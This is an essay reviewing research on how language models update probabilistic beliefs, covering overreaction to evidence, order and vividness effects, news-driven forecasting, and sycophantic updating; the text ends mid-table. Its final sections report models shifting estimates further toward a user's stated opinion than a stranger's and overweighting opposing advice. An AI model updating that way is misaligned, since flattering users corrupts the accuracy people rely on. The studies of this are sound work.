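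These results show that accuracy depends on the task, but not which way the models erred, because belief loss measures how much a wrong probability worsens decisions, whether it is too high or too low. It can also miss small errors. If the true probability is 44% and a model estimates 48%, both numbers lead to the same decision at all nine levels of cost, so the loss is zero.

Some of the apparent errors may also come from an ambiguous prompt. The outcome in these tables depended on how many features were present, but the prompt didn't include this rule. It could reasonably be read to mean that the outcome depended on which features were present. When Sun and colleagues calculated the correct answers under that reading, the belief loss fell.

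The main difficulty may be judging how strong the evidence is. Models with reasoning do well on the protein problems, which supply the likelihoods, while models overreact on biological hypotheses like those in EDB-Bio, which don't supply them. GPT-5.6-Sol's results on EDB-Bio also support this explanation, because the model combined conflicting results almost perfectly but still made updates that were too large. I think this is the most useful part of the third view, although it predicts where errors will occur better than it predicts their direction.

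### Poker and chemistry

Poker is a good test of whether a model responds to the strength of evidence, because some bets reveal much more than others. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B about its opponent's cards in two-player games. They compared each belief with two benchmarks, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions.

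The model stayed closer to the card-only benchmark, as if it had updated too little on the betting. The difference was small, at 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, but unlikely to be due to chance. The model's individual updates, however, were three to six times too large. Large updates can still leave a model close to where it started, as they did with Claude Opus 5 on EDB-Bio. Here the updates were almost unrelated to the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06.

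The model also neglected base rates. It gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%.

Ilanyan and Jain describe the updates as nearly fixed in size. If they were fixed, the model would overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, like the made-up model above but with an even flatter response. But a correlation this low could also mean that the updates were mostly noise. The result shows that a model can ignore the strength of evidence, but it doesn't show that current models do, because Llama-3.1-70B is an old model.

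*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model chose batches of experiments over ten rounds to find the best combination of ingredients or conditions. After each round, a second model read the first model's reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each option was to be part of the best combination.

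These beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of data as after later ones. Movement is measured as a sum of squares, so the typical first change was about 1.7 times as large as later changes. The researchers suggest that the first batch replaced most of the model's prior beliefs and that later updates were better calibrated.

A large first update isn't necessarily a mistake, because a forecaster often learns the most from the first data. The stronger evidence of error is that the models overreacted at every step, even after a correction for noise, on all the datasets for which the researchers measured beliefs.

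This study counts against one version of the third view, that models stick to their beliefs on familiar subjects and overreact on unfamiliar ones. To test the role of prior knowledge, the researchers gave models one version of the task with full chemical names, one with generic labels and chemical descriptions, and one written as a puzzle with no mention of chemistry. The models overreacted by similar amounts in all three. But every version provided new data, whereas He and colleagues found entrenchment when models reasoned without any.

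### Larger models are more consistent but still move too little

Model size could also explain some of the disagreement. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models that had been trained to predict text but not to act as chatbots. In one example, a speaker says they prefer reading social observers, which should raise the odds that their favourite author is Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. The researchers measured the probability the model gave each author before and after this sentence, and the probability it gave the sentence for a fan of each author. They could then calculate the update that the model's own probabilities required.

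Larger models were more consistent. The correlation between actual and required updates rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in a Qwen model with almost 15 billion parameters. Across all the models, this measure correlated strongly with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.91).

But every model updated too little by its own standard. When the required update grew by 10 decibans, the actual update grew by only about 3 to 5. Larger models were usually closer to 10, but the best in the published comparison reached only 4.8. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, because a model that always updated by half the required amount would have a correlation of 1.

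Imran and colleagues note that the shortfall was related to how improbable the evidence sentences were. A model's chance of writing a particular sentence depends on the sentence's wording as well as its meaning, so the required update may not fairly measure what a reader learns from the sentence. The result also comes from small models without chatbot training, so it doesn't conflict with the overreaction that Igoe and colleagues found in the probabilities that much larger chatbots stated.

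### How much evidence a belief rests on

The same new evidence should move some beliefs more than others. After one head in two tosses, or 32 heads in 64, the best estimate for the next toss is 50%. Another run of heads should change the first estimate much more than the second. *Same Answer, Different Future*, published in November 2026, calls the current prediction a belief's content and the number of observations behind it its weight. (This is different from the weight of evidence measured in decibans.)

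The researchers set up beliefs in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, then showed them new tosses. They used how far each model's estimate moved to calculate how many tosses its earlier belief was worth. A belief based on 64 tosses should be worth 64. Depending on the model, it was worth between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed the tosses, and between 9 and 151 when the prompt gave only the totals.

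Suppose a coin lands heads in 32 of 64 tosses, then in 12 of 16 new tosses. The table shows what a perfect reasoner, starting from 50% each time, would answer if it gave the old evidence each of these weights.

| Weight given to the 64 old tosses | Estimate after 16 new tosses | Size of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 (correct) | 54.9% | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 60.5% | 10.5 points |
| 151 | 52.4% | 2.4 points |

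The same new tosses can therefore cause an update that is twice or half the correct size. Larger models were no closer to the correct weight. Imran and colleagues' finding about size was more encouraging, but their study measured consistency rather than whether updates were the right size, and its largest model was much smaller.

The three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters come close to the pattern that the third view predicts. They gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses, whether it described 8 or 64. Suppose a model always used 36. After a summary of 8 tosses, half of them heads, the 16 new tosses should raise its estimate by 15 points, but would raise it by only 7. After a summary of 64, they would again raise it by 7, when the correct increase is 5. Giving every summary the same weight would therefore produce underreaction after the short summary and overreaction after the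 long one, within the same format.

Here the researchers varied the strength of the old evidence rather than the new, so this doesn't show how the models treat weak and strong new evidence. Reasoning also removed most of the error. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the conversation, the models gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either format. They then relied on the written count even when it was wrong.

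### The missing test

To confirm the main claim of the third view, someone would need to show that one model overreacts to weak evidence and underreacts to strong evidence when both are in the same format. Gao and colleagues' artificial series come fairly close to such a test, and the results count against the claim. Qwen3-32B overreacted less as the latest value became more informative, but it never began to underreact.

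Zeng and Zhang (2026) varied the strength of evidence more directly in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. They had Qwen3-8B estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the patient's history and the model's previous estimate fixed, then changed the latest breathing measurements by a small, moderate or large amount.

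| Change in the measurements | Average rise in estimated risk when they worsened | Average fall when they improved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtle | 16 points | 12 points |
| Moderate | 31 points | 19 points |
| Strong | 45 points | 26 points |

The updates grew with the strength of the evidence in nearly every case, unlike the fixed-size updates in poker, and a neutral addition had no effect. Moderate and strong bad news also had more effect than matching good news, even after Zeng and Zhang allowed for how far each estimate could rise or fall. But they had no correct answer to compare these updates with, so it is unclear whether either a rise of 16 points for a subtle change or a rise of 45 for a strong one is too large or too small.

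A better test would use signals with known likelihood ratios, described in ordinary language. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) does this with people, who read a short story and then see some signals that are 1.5 times as likely under one explanation as under the other, and others that are equally likely under both. Researchers could give models the same kind of story with signals worth 1, 2, 5 and 10 decibans.

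Tests of this claim would need many repeated answers when the evidence is weak. One deciban of evidence raises a 20% estimate only to 24%, and in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) the smaller models' answers to an identical prompt differed by 8 to 10 points on average. That study also suggests that models tend to answer in round numbers, which can hide small updates. When the evidence is strong, the prior should be fairly low, because otherwise a model that avoids answers near 100% would seem to underreact.

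Asking for the prior and posterior in one conversation as well as in separate ones would also help. Filbry and colleagues found that models' probabilities for related events contradicted each other far more often across conversations than within one. Many studies collect the prior and posterior in separate conversations, so some of what they count as updating could be this inconsistency.

Tests with real news have another problem, which is that whoever prepares the evidence may know what happened. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) measured how quickly forecasts moved towards the truth as models received more background. Forecasts moved about four times as fast when the evidence came from a process with access to the outcomes. Knowing the outcome can lead someone to turn a weak story into a strong one without the researcher noticing, so the first version of the test should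 use invented cases. A response ratio above 1 at every strength of evidence would favour general overreaction, while a fall from above 1 to below 1 as the evidence got stronger would support the third view, which currently lacks such a result.

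## Whether recent or vivid evidence gets extra weight

A breaking news story is usually recent, often dramatic, and often last in the prompt, so any of these features could cause a model to overreact to it. Suppose a prompt contains an old poll and a newer one. The newer poll deserves more weight wherever it appears, so if swapping the two changes the model's answer, the cause is their order. If the answer changes when a description of weeping supporters is added to the article about the newer poll, the cause is probably vividness.

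Few experiments separate the effects of how recent evidence is, where it appears in the prompt, and how vivid it is. When a prompt lists stock returns in date order, for example, the latest return also comes last, so a model that extrapolates from that return could be favouring it for its date or its position. Researchers have tested the effect of position fairly well, recent news less well, and vividness hardly at all.

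### Extra weight for the latest message

The clearest evidence of a recency effect comes from arithmetic. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models problems such as 4 × 28 + 15 and suggested an answer, either as the output of a calculator or in a sentence from the user. They had already measured how much probability each model gave to the possible answers without any suggestion. They then fitted a simple rule to the change:

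new log-odds = w × old log-odds + pull of the evidence

The log-odds compare the suggested answer with the correct one, and the pull is how strongly the message favours the suggested answer. Bayes' rule carries the old log-odds over in full, so their weight w is 1. In the nine models, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model underweighted its old log-odds.

If a model applies this discount each time a message arrives, the order of the messages matters. For example, with a weight of 0.4, a model starts at 50% and gets two messages of equal strength, one for a claim and one against it. Each is worth one unit of natural log-odds (a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, or 4.3 decibans).

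| | Message for the claim comes first | Message against the claim comes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the first message | 1.0 (73%) | −1.0 (27%) |
| Calculation for the second | 0.4 × 1.0 − 1.0 | 0.4 × −1.0 + 1.0 |
| After the second message | −0.6 (35%) | 0.6 (65%) |
| Bayes' rule | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |

Under this rule, the first message would keep only 6% of its original effect after three more messages. The rule would also produce something like base-rate neglect. A message that favoured neither side would still raise an estimate from 10% to 29%, because it would shrink the old log-odds towards zero.

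Kawada and Kellis tested the rule by giving each model two messages in both orders. Later messages counted for more, but the effect was smaller than the rule implies. Under the rule, switching the order should have changed the final log-odds by 0.47 to 0.91, depending on the model, for each unit of difference in strength between the messages. The actual change was 0.08 to 0.44. If opposing messages behaved the same way, the two orders in the table would produce final probabilities of about 48% and 52% for the least affected model, and 39% and 61% for the most affected one.

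The models also largely ignored a message that repeated an earlier one word for word, which is sensible. This is only partly reassuring for news, because different outlets report the same event in different words. The small models in Yuan and colleagues' test wrongly raised their forecasts more often when they saw all the earlier headlines.

These experiments used problems with definite solutions, so the results may not carry over to forecasts. A weight below 1 may also be defensible, because on most of the harder problems the models initially gave one wrong answer more probability than the correct one. Someone who knows that their first guesses are overconfident should discount them when a calculator disagrees. But this would only justify discounting the first guess once, not discounting all the accumulated evidence again with every new message, which creates the order effect.

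### Early and late evidence in a list

In EDB-Bio, the biology benchmark, several models had the opposite bias. Igoe and colleagues took one highly relevant result that supported the hypothesis and put it in position 1, 4, 7 or 10 of a list of ten. The other nine results were neutral and stayed in the same order, so the lists differed only in the position of the relevant result. The table shows how much higher the model's estimate was when that result came first than when it came later, averaged over 768 hypotheses.

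| Model | Extra effect of coming first (decibans) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier trained on the benchmark | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| Qwen3, no written reasoning | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Trained Qwen3, no written reasoning | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
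| Trained Qwen3, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

Four models gave more weight to earlier evidence (a primacy effect), two gave slightly more weight to later evidence, and GPT-5.6-Sol showed no clear difference. All of these effects are small. The largest would shift an estimate near 50% by about 6 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5's would shift it by less than 2. The order of the evidence therefore probably explains little of the overreaction that Igoe and colleagues found in the same models.

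Written reasoning lowered the figure by about half a deciban in both versions of Qwen3, although the interval for the untrained version barely excludes zero. The classifier had the largest order effect but also the best Brier score, so a model can forecast well overall and still be affected by the order in which it sees evidence.

When the trained Qwen3 answered without written reasoning, the important result had about as much effect in last place as in first, and less in between. An experiment that compared only the first and last positions would have missed this order effect.

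Kawada and Kellis's rule doesn't describe these results. If each item in the list counted as a separate message with a weight of 0.4, an important result worth 5 decibans would have its full effect in last place and almost none in first place. The figure in the table would then be about −1.8, and none of the seven models came close to that. The discount may apply when someone proposes an answer to a model that already has one, and not when a model reads a list of evidence before answering. The two studies also used mostly different models, so we can't be sure the format explains the difference.

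The order of evidence also affects models in curve-fitting. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models such as GPT-4o a few points from an unknown curve and asked for its value elsewhere. They revealed the same points in different orders and compared the models with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method whose final answer doesn't depend on the order. The models' confidence fell and then recovered as points arrived. The fall came early when the most informative points came first and late when they came last. The models' final predictions could also differ when the same points came in a different order.

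Lei and Cooper also inserted one point that contradicted the others. Accuracy dropped abruptly and recovered least when the contradictory point came late, which is consistent with the model giving late evidence extra weight. But they measured confidence by the probability of the digits the model wrote, and the model wrote no reasoning, so the result may not apply to the probabilities a reasoning model states.

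In one medical simulation, early evidence seemed to have a lasting effect. For *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) had copies of GPT-4o play specialists who saw a child with sudden psychiatric symptoms and wrote notes in a shared record. They varied the order of the specialists and tracked whether a simulated paediatrician thought an infection was the cause. The order changed the paediatrician's view, and early notes kept influencing the discussion even after later evidence contradicted them. But each specialist could read the earlier notes and see the results of tests that others had ordered. Changing the order therefore also changed the evidence, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of order.

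### Why position might matter

Part of the explanation may be how models learn to find information in their prompts. Models often miss facts in the middle of a long text but find those near the beginning and end. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, reproduced this pattern by training small models from scratch on lists of 64 words.

One group of models learned to repeat a whole list of words in any order. They did this almost perfectly but tended to start from the beginning. A second group learned to repeat only the last few words and was best at those nearest the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the two ends of the list better than the middle. A larger Llama model trained on both still recalled nearly everything, but it now started from both ends.

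A simple explanation for the recency effect is therefore that the training task rewarded attention to recent words. Training on ordinary text may reward it too, since a topic mentioned a sentence ago is more likely to come up again than one mentioned ten pages ago.

The primacy effect is harder to explain, because repeating the whole list requires every word equally. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it partly to the fact that most language models process text from left to right. Each word is processed using only the words before it, so the first item in a list of ten can affect how the model processes the other nine, while the last can affect none of them. When they tested two other designs, a recurrent network, which also processes text from left to right, showed a strong primacy effect, but T5, which processes the list in both directions at once, did not.

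A second cause is the attention sink. A language model's attention weights determine how much each earlier word influences the current one, and the first few words of a text often get very large weights even when they mean little. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted these sinks, the primacy effect disappeared and the models became worse at repeating the whole list, but their recall of the last few words didn't change.

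Both causes concern finding information, but a model can find all the evidence and still weigh it badly. They probably matter more for a forecaster with dozens of full articles in its prompt than for one reading ten short laboratory results. We also can't use them to predict which effect will be stronger in a given model, and the EDB-Bio results differ even between versions of Qwen3.

Small changes in layout can also matter. *Same Answer, Different Future* tested models with coin tosses and found that the smaller ones gave old tosses less weight when a line break separated them from new tosses. A forecasting system that puts each news item in its own section might therefore unintentionally weaken the effect of earlier items.

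### What recent news does to forecasts

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) describe two errors that closely match the worry that models overreact to news. They gave four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 150 forecasting questions from January to July 2025. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news excerpts from before the question opened.

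The first error, called recency bias, appeared in a question about whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, a model answered no, on the grounds that the index was unlikely to pass that level so soon. After reading that the index was "flirting with 6000" and reaching record highs, it wrongly answered yes, with a confidence of 0.54.

The second error is giving too much weight to rumours. Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model first answered no with a confidence of 0.85. It then read headlines suggesting that such an increase was likely, and answered yes with a confidence of 0.65. The tariffs never took effect. If these numbers are the model's confidence in each answer, its probability that tariffs would exceed 150% rose from 15% to 65%. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 10, which is very high for stories about what might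 happen.

Karkar and Chopra identified these errors by reading the models' explanations, which is weak support for a general bias because an explanation may not reflect what changed the answer. They also illustrate each error with a case in which news turned a right answer into a wrong one, but even perfect updates sometimes do that. The S&P 500 example isn't clearly a mistake, since a rising index already near 6,000 does have a better chance of passing 6,050, and 54% is close to even odds.

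The accuracy figures give a more balanced picture. This table shows the average share of correct answers for the four models, with 25 questions in each category:

| Category | Without news | With news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| All questions | 64% | 62% |

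News helped most in finance, the category that seems to include the S&P 500 question. Overall, GPT-5 answered 99 questions correctly with news and 94 without. With so few questions, many of these differences could be due to chance.

Some of the Brier scores can't be right, though they might otherwise be more useful than accuracy here. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its yes-or-no answers, its score could have been no worse than 0.34. The model may have stated its confidence in its answer instead of the probability of "yes", which the scoring formula uses.

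The experiment also can't separate recency from the other explanations. The news was recent, it came at the end of the prompt, and some of it was dramatic. It was also the only evidence the model had beyond its training. A model that gave too much weight to whatever it had just read would make the same errors with old news.

### More articles, higher forecasts

News can also raise forecasts regardless of what it reports. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested two small open models on 500 resolved questions, of which only 15% ended in "yes". The models could search a collection of 17.4 million news articles from before each forecast date.

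| Model and set-up | Average forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no news | 33% | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with news | 49% | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with news, stricter article selection and a reminder about base rates | 39% | 0.184 |
| Hermes-3-8B, no news | 42% | 0.192 |
| Hermes-3-8B, with news | 48% | 0.226 |
| Always answering 15% | 15% | 0.127 |

Both models' forecasts were already much too high without news, and news raised them further. The articles did contain useful information, because both models became slightly better at telling which events were more likely. But the harm from the overall rise in the forecasts outweighed this improvement.

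Forecasts seemed to rise with the number of articles. Qwen2.5-7B's average forecast was 20% when the search found nothing useful and 46% when it found three to five articles. Some of this difference could be legitimate, since events that are about to happen may attract more coverage. Lu and Zhang therefore also added five balanced articles to each question, which raised the average forecast by another 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the set-up. The rise was about 4 points in Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary set-up, where two runs on the same question typically differed by 6. It would therefore be hard to see in a single forecast, but it shows up in the average over 500 questions.

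Discounting the prior, as in Kawada and Kellis's rule, could explain part of this, because it would pull low forecasts towards 50% whenever a new article arrived. But it can't easily explain why balanced articles raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 49% to about 53%. A simpler possibility is that the models treated any article on the subject as a sign that the event might happen. Journalists write about a possible resignation when people are talking about one, and rarely report that a minister is staying in office, so a forecaster has to allow for this. The rise was smaller when the model made a separate forecast from each article.

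Lu and Zhang also found that the publisher's name made almost no difference. They labelled the same one-sided articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites, or the outlets that appeared most often in the collection. The articles moved Qwen2.5-7B's average forecast by about 21 percentage points under all three labels. A careful reader would give an unfamiliar website less weight than a news agency, at least for a surprising claim.

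Larger models can also neglect a source's reliability, but how much they do so depends heavily on how the evidence is presented. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) measured how much a model's decisions changed when two sources swapped track records and all other facts stayed the same. For Qwen3.5-27B, the change was 1 percentage point in the original format and 25.6 points in another. For Qwen3.6-27B, it rose from 4.6 to 13.6 points. The researchers concluded that putting the facts in a table mattered less than telling the model how to weigh them. A model that ignores a source's reliability in one prompt may therefore be able to use it in another.

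A similar test for rumours keeps the claim the same and changes only its status. *Hearsay or Fact?* set up this comparison by introducing the same sentence either as something the model had learned or as something that "someone said". The paper reports that a search found no earlier studies making this comparison in language models.

### Direct tests of vividness

Almost no published work varies how dramatic the evidence is while holding its strength fixed. The closest experiment used emotional pictures unrelated to the question.

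Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond and a stock. The bond always paid $3. A good stock paid $10 three times in four and lost $10 otherwise, and a bad stock had the odds reversed. Before each choice, the model looked at one of 691 pictures, such as a marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described the memories the picture brought to mind. Zheng told the model that the picture was irrelevant. After the choice, the model saw the stock's payoff and gave the probability that the stock was good.

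Positive pictures made the models more likely to choose the stock. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups, from most negative to most positive, and each step up raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng reports a total of 16.8 points over ten steps, but there are only nine steps from the first group to the tenth, so the total is about 15.

The pictures changed the stated probabilities by only about 0.03 points per step, which was not statistically significant, and the probabilities stayed close to those given by Bayes' rule. But the models didn't act on their estimates consistently. With these payoffs, the stock is the better choice only if the probability that it is good exceeds 80%, and the models often chose it at lower probabilities. The pictures affected the GPT-5 models less than the older models.

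This is limited evidence against the idea that vividness distorts probabilities. The model gave its probability after the choice and the payoff, so the picture was no longer the latest thing it had seen. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, the effect was still small but became statistically significant. The probabilities were also easy to work out, because each payoff had a known likelihood ratio of 3. Emotion may have more influence when a model has to judge for itself how strong the evidence is. Most importantly, the pictures weren't evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how a model reacts when the evidence itself is vivid.

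Zheng's result also shows why studies of vividness should measure beliefs separately from decisions. An experimenter who looked only at the models' investments would have wrongly concluded that the pictures changed their beliefs.

Other studies that seem to cover vividness mostly test something else. CogBias has a category called "Information Processing & Salience", but its main measure is whether a model's choice between two options depends on which one comes first. Huang and colleagues found that this happened in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. These order effects are large, but they involve choices rather than probabilities, and neither option was more vivid than the other. The prompts that mention vivid events are general advice about whether to trust what comes easily to mind, and don't vary how dramatic the evidence is.

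The coin-toss experiments in *Same Answer, Different Future* presented the same information in different forms. Qwen3-32B's estimate responded about twice as strongly to new tosses when the prompt gave them as a dry count as when it listed every toss, and the difference was larger in Qwen3.8-27B. This is probably because a long list is hard to count, but it shows that extra detail can weaken a model's response.

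Researchers could easily run a proper test using a story about a factory inspection that is three times as likely to fail an unsafe factory as a safe one. The plain version would report that the factory failed, and the vivid version would add the sound of the alarm and a frightened worker's words. Both versions would say that alarms sound at every failed inspection and always frighten the staff, so the added details would carry no further information. Each version would appear both first and last among several other reports, to separate the effect of vividness from that of order.

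The main practical difficulty is noise. If answers varied as much as the smaller models' did in *Hearsay or Fact?*, researchers would need roughly 250 answers to each version to detect a 2-point difference reliably. They would also need several different stories to be sure that the result didn't depend on the alarm and worker in one story.

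## How far models move on a user's claim

In a conversation, the newest evidence is often the user's opinion, and a model is often right to move towards it. Updating is sycophantic when the model moves further than the user's reliability justifies. Many experiments don't specify how reliable the user is, which makes it hard to tell sycophantic updating from good updating.

### What a claim is worth

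Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. When this user says "yes", the likelihood ratio is 70/30, or 2.3. A model that gave "yes" a 30% chance should therefore move to 50%. A move to 80% implies a likelihood ratio of 9.3, which would be correct for a user who is right about 90% of the time.

| User's reliability | Likelihood ratio | Weight (decibans) | Correct answer from 30% |
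| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 39% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 3.7 | 50% |
| 90% | 9 | 9.5 | 79% |

If the user says "yes" again without giving a new reason, the model should stay at 50%. A model that treated each repetition as independent evidence would go to 70% after the second "yes" and 84% after the third. In practice, a user who repeats a claim after reading a good counterargument may be showing some extra confidence, but that is usually much weaker evidence than the first statement.

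The same user's claim can be stronger evidence when a question has more than two possible answers. The rule that Kawada and Kellis derive for an ideal reasoner depends on how often the source is right and on which mistakes it tends to make. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time on questions with four options. If the user's errors are spread evenly, each wrong option gets 10% of the answers, and a claim favours the named option over any other by seven to one. But if everyone who gets the question wrong believes the same myth, a claim that the myth is true favours it over the correct answer by only 2.3 to one. A model should therefore be harder to persuade of a popular misconception than of an answer that few people would give by mistake.

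### Comparing a user with a stranger

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested whether models change their estimates more when an opinion comes from the user than when the same opinion comes from someone else. They asked models how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a behaviour was socially acceptable. For each item, the model gave a prior, a posterior after a piece of evidence, and the probability of that evidence both if the outcome happened and if it didn't. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior that the model's own numbers imply.

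The evidence in one negotiation might be that both speakers are willing to compromise. The researchers asked for the probability of a deal in three ways:

- In the abstract condition, the prompt gave the evidence as a fact and mentioned nobody's opinion.
- In the third-party condition, it said that a named person believed there would be a deal because of the evidence.
- In the user condition, it replaced the person's name with "I".

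The opinion and the reason for it are the same in the last two conditions, so the difference between them is meant to isolate sycophancy. The table shows the average shift towards the stated opinion, converted to decibans.

| Model | User's opinion compared with none | Third party's opinion compared with none | User compared with third party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 5.0 | −0.2 | 5.1 |
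| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.4 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Every model moved further for the user than for the third party. All of these differences were statistically significant, but they varied a lot in size. The extra shift would move a 50% estimate to 76% for the smallest Llama, but only to 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini responded noticeably to opinions, but it gave the third party's nearly as much weight as the user's.

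The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers collected the answers. When they sampled five answers per question instead of taking the single most likely one, the smallest Llama's extra shift fell from 5.1 decibans to 1.5. They pooled the three tasks, so the figures don't show whether a user's claim moves models more on moral questions than on forecasts.

A larger shift for the user isn't always a mistake. The comparison assumes that the user and the stranger are equally reliable, but someone who shares a negotiation may have taken part in it. Researchers could rule this out by stating in the prompt that both people had read only the same part of the conversation.

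### Does sycophancy always make an update worse?

Atwell and colleagues also measured the gap between each stated posterior and the one calculated from the model's own numbers. Before the user gave an opinion, the typical gap was between 0.20 and 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. Adding the opinion changed the gap by −0.03 to +0.06, so on average the opinion made little difference to the models' consistency.

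The average change is small because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancel. The gap grew when a model had already moved its estimate too far before it was given the opinion, and shrank when the model hadn't moved it far enough. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the changes were +0.03 and −0.09, respectively.

This pattern is mostly arithmetic. When a model estimates 60%, a push to 70% necessarily increases its error if its numbers imply 50% and reduces it if they imply 80%. Atwell and colleagues reasonably call the second case right for the wrong reason, since flattery offsets an underreaction.

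A bigger problem is that the implied posterior leaves out the user's opinion. It is what the model should believe given only the evidence, so a model that correctly learned something from a well-informed user would count as less rational. The researchers could fix this by also asking how likely the user would be to hold that opinion if the outcome did or didn't happen, and including those numbers in the calculation.

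### Stubborn and too yielding at once

Another solution is to tell the model how reliable its adviser is, as Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and measured confidence from the models' output probabilities. They then gave each model advice from a fictional second language model, along with that adviser's stated accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or was blank. The prompt showed the model's first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

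Gemma 3 12B, the study's main model, changed its answer 13% of the time when its initial answer was visible and 33% of the time when it was hidden. Showing the answer raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although it added no new information. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, so having an answer in the prompt was not enough to cause it.

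In a much easier task, the researchers showed Gemma a wrong answer and presented it as Gemma's own. Gemma changed that answer about three-quarters of the time, so it wasn't blindly copying, either.

But the same model gave opposing advice too much weight. With its first answer hidden, its confidence moved 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule required after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. These ratios compare changes in percentage points, not decibans. When the advice was blank, the model's confidence was almost exactly right on average, so asking the question a second time doesn't explain the drop after opposing advice.

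Its changes of mind show how large this error was. When there are two options, a model should accept opposing advice only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. The table compares this rule with what Gemma did when its answer was hidden:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if its confidence is below | Usually switched if its confidence was below |
| --- | --- | --- |
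| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma treated an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, as if it were right 77% of the time. It treated the adviser with 70% accuracy as if it were right 96% of the time, an even larger overreaction than that of the model in the first example, which moved from 30% to 80%.

So one model can both overreact to opposing advice and favor its own earlier answer too strongly, and which error we see depends on what is in the prompt. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low when that answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. In an ordinary conversation the earlier answer is visible, so the two errors partly cancel out. An experimenter who looked only at the final confidence could conclude that the model adjusts to criticism fairly well.

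GPT-4o and a larger Gemma showed the same two tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview also favoured its visible answer, but the researchers couldn't get the output probabilities they needed to measure how strongly it responded to contradiction. All these models are old now. The prompt said the adviser had learned from the same data, which suggests it would make some of the same mistakes. Agreement from such an adviser deserves less weight than the researchers' calculation gave it, so the models may have overreacted to support as well.

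The stubbornness may also affect the probabilities models state in words. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that a model's reported confidence depends more on its commitment to an answer than on whether the answer is right.

### Training on a model's own numbers

Atwell and colleagues tried two ways of training sycophancy out of the smallest Llama, neither of which requires the correct answers. For BayesSFT, they collected the 600 posteriors that best matched the model's own priors and likelihoods, then trained the model to give those posteriors whether the prompt contained the user's opinion, a third party's or none. For BayesDPO, they trained the model on pairs of possible posteriors to prefer the one closer to what Bayes' rule gives.

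Both methods made the model's answers more consistent with its own numbers. Their effect on sycophancy was less clear. The table gives shifts in decibans, as before:

| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | User's opinion compared with none | Third party's opinion compared with none | User compared with third party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, single answer | 5.0 | −0.2 | 5.1 |
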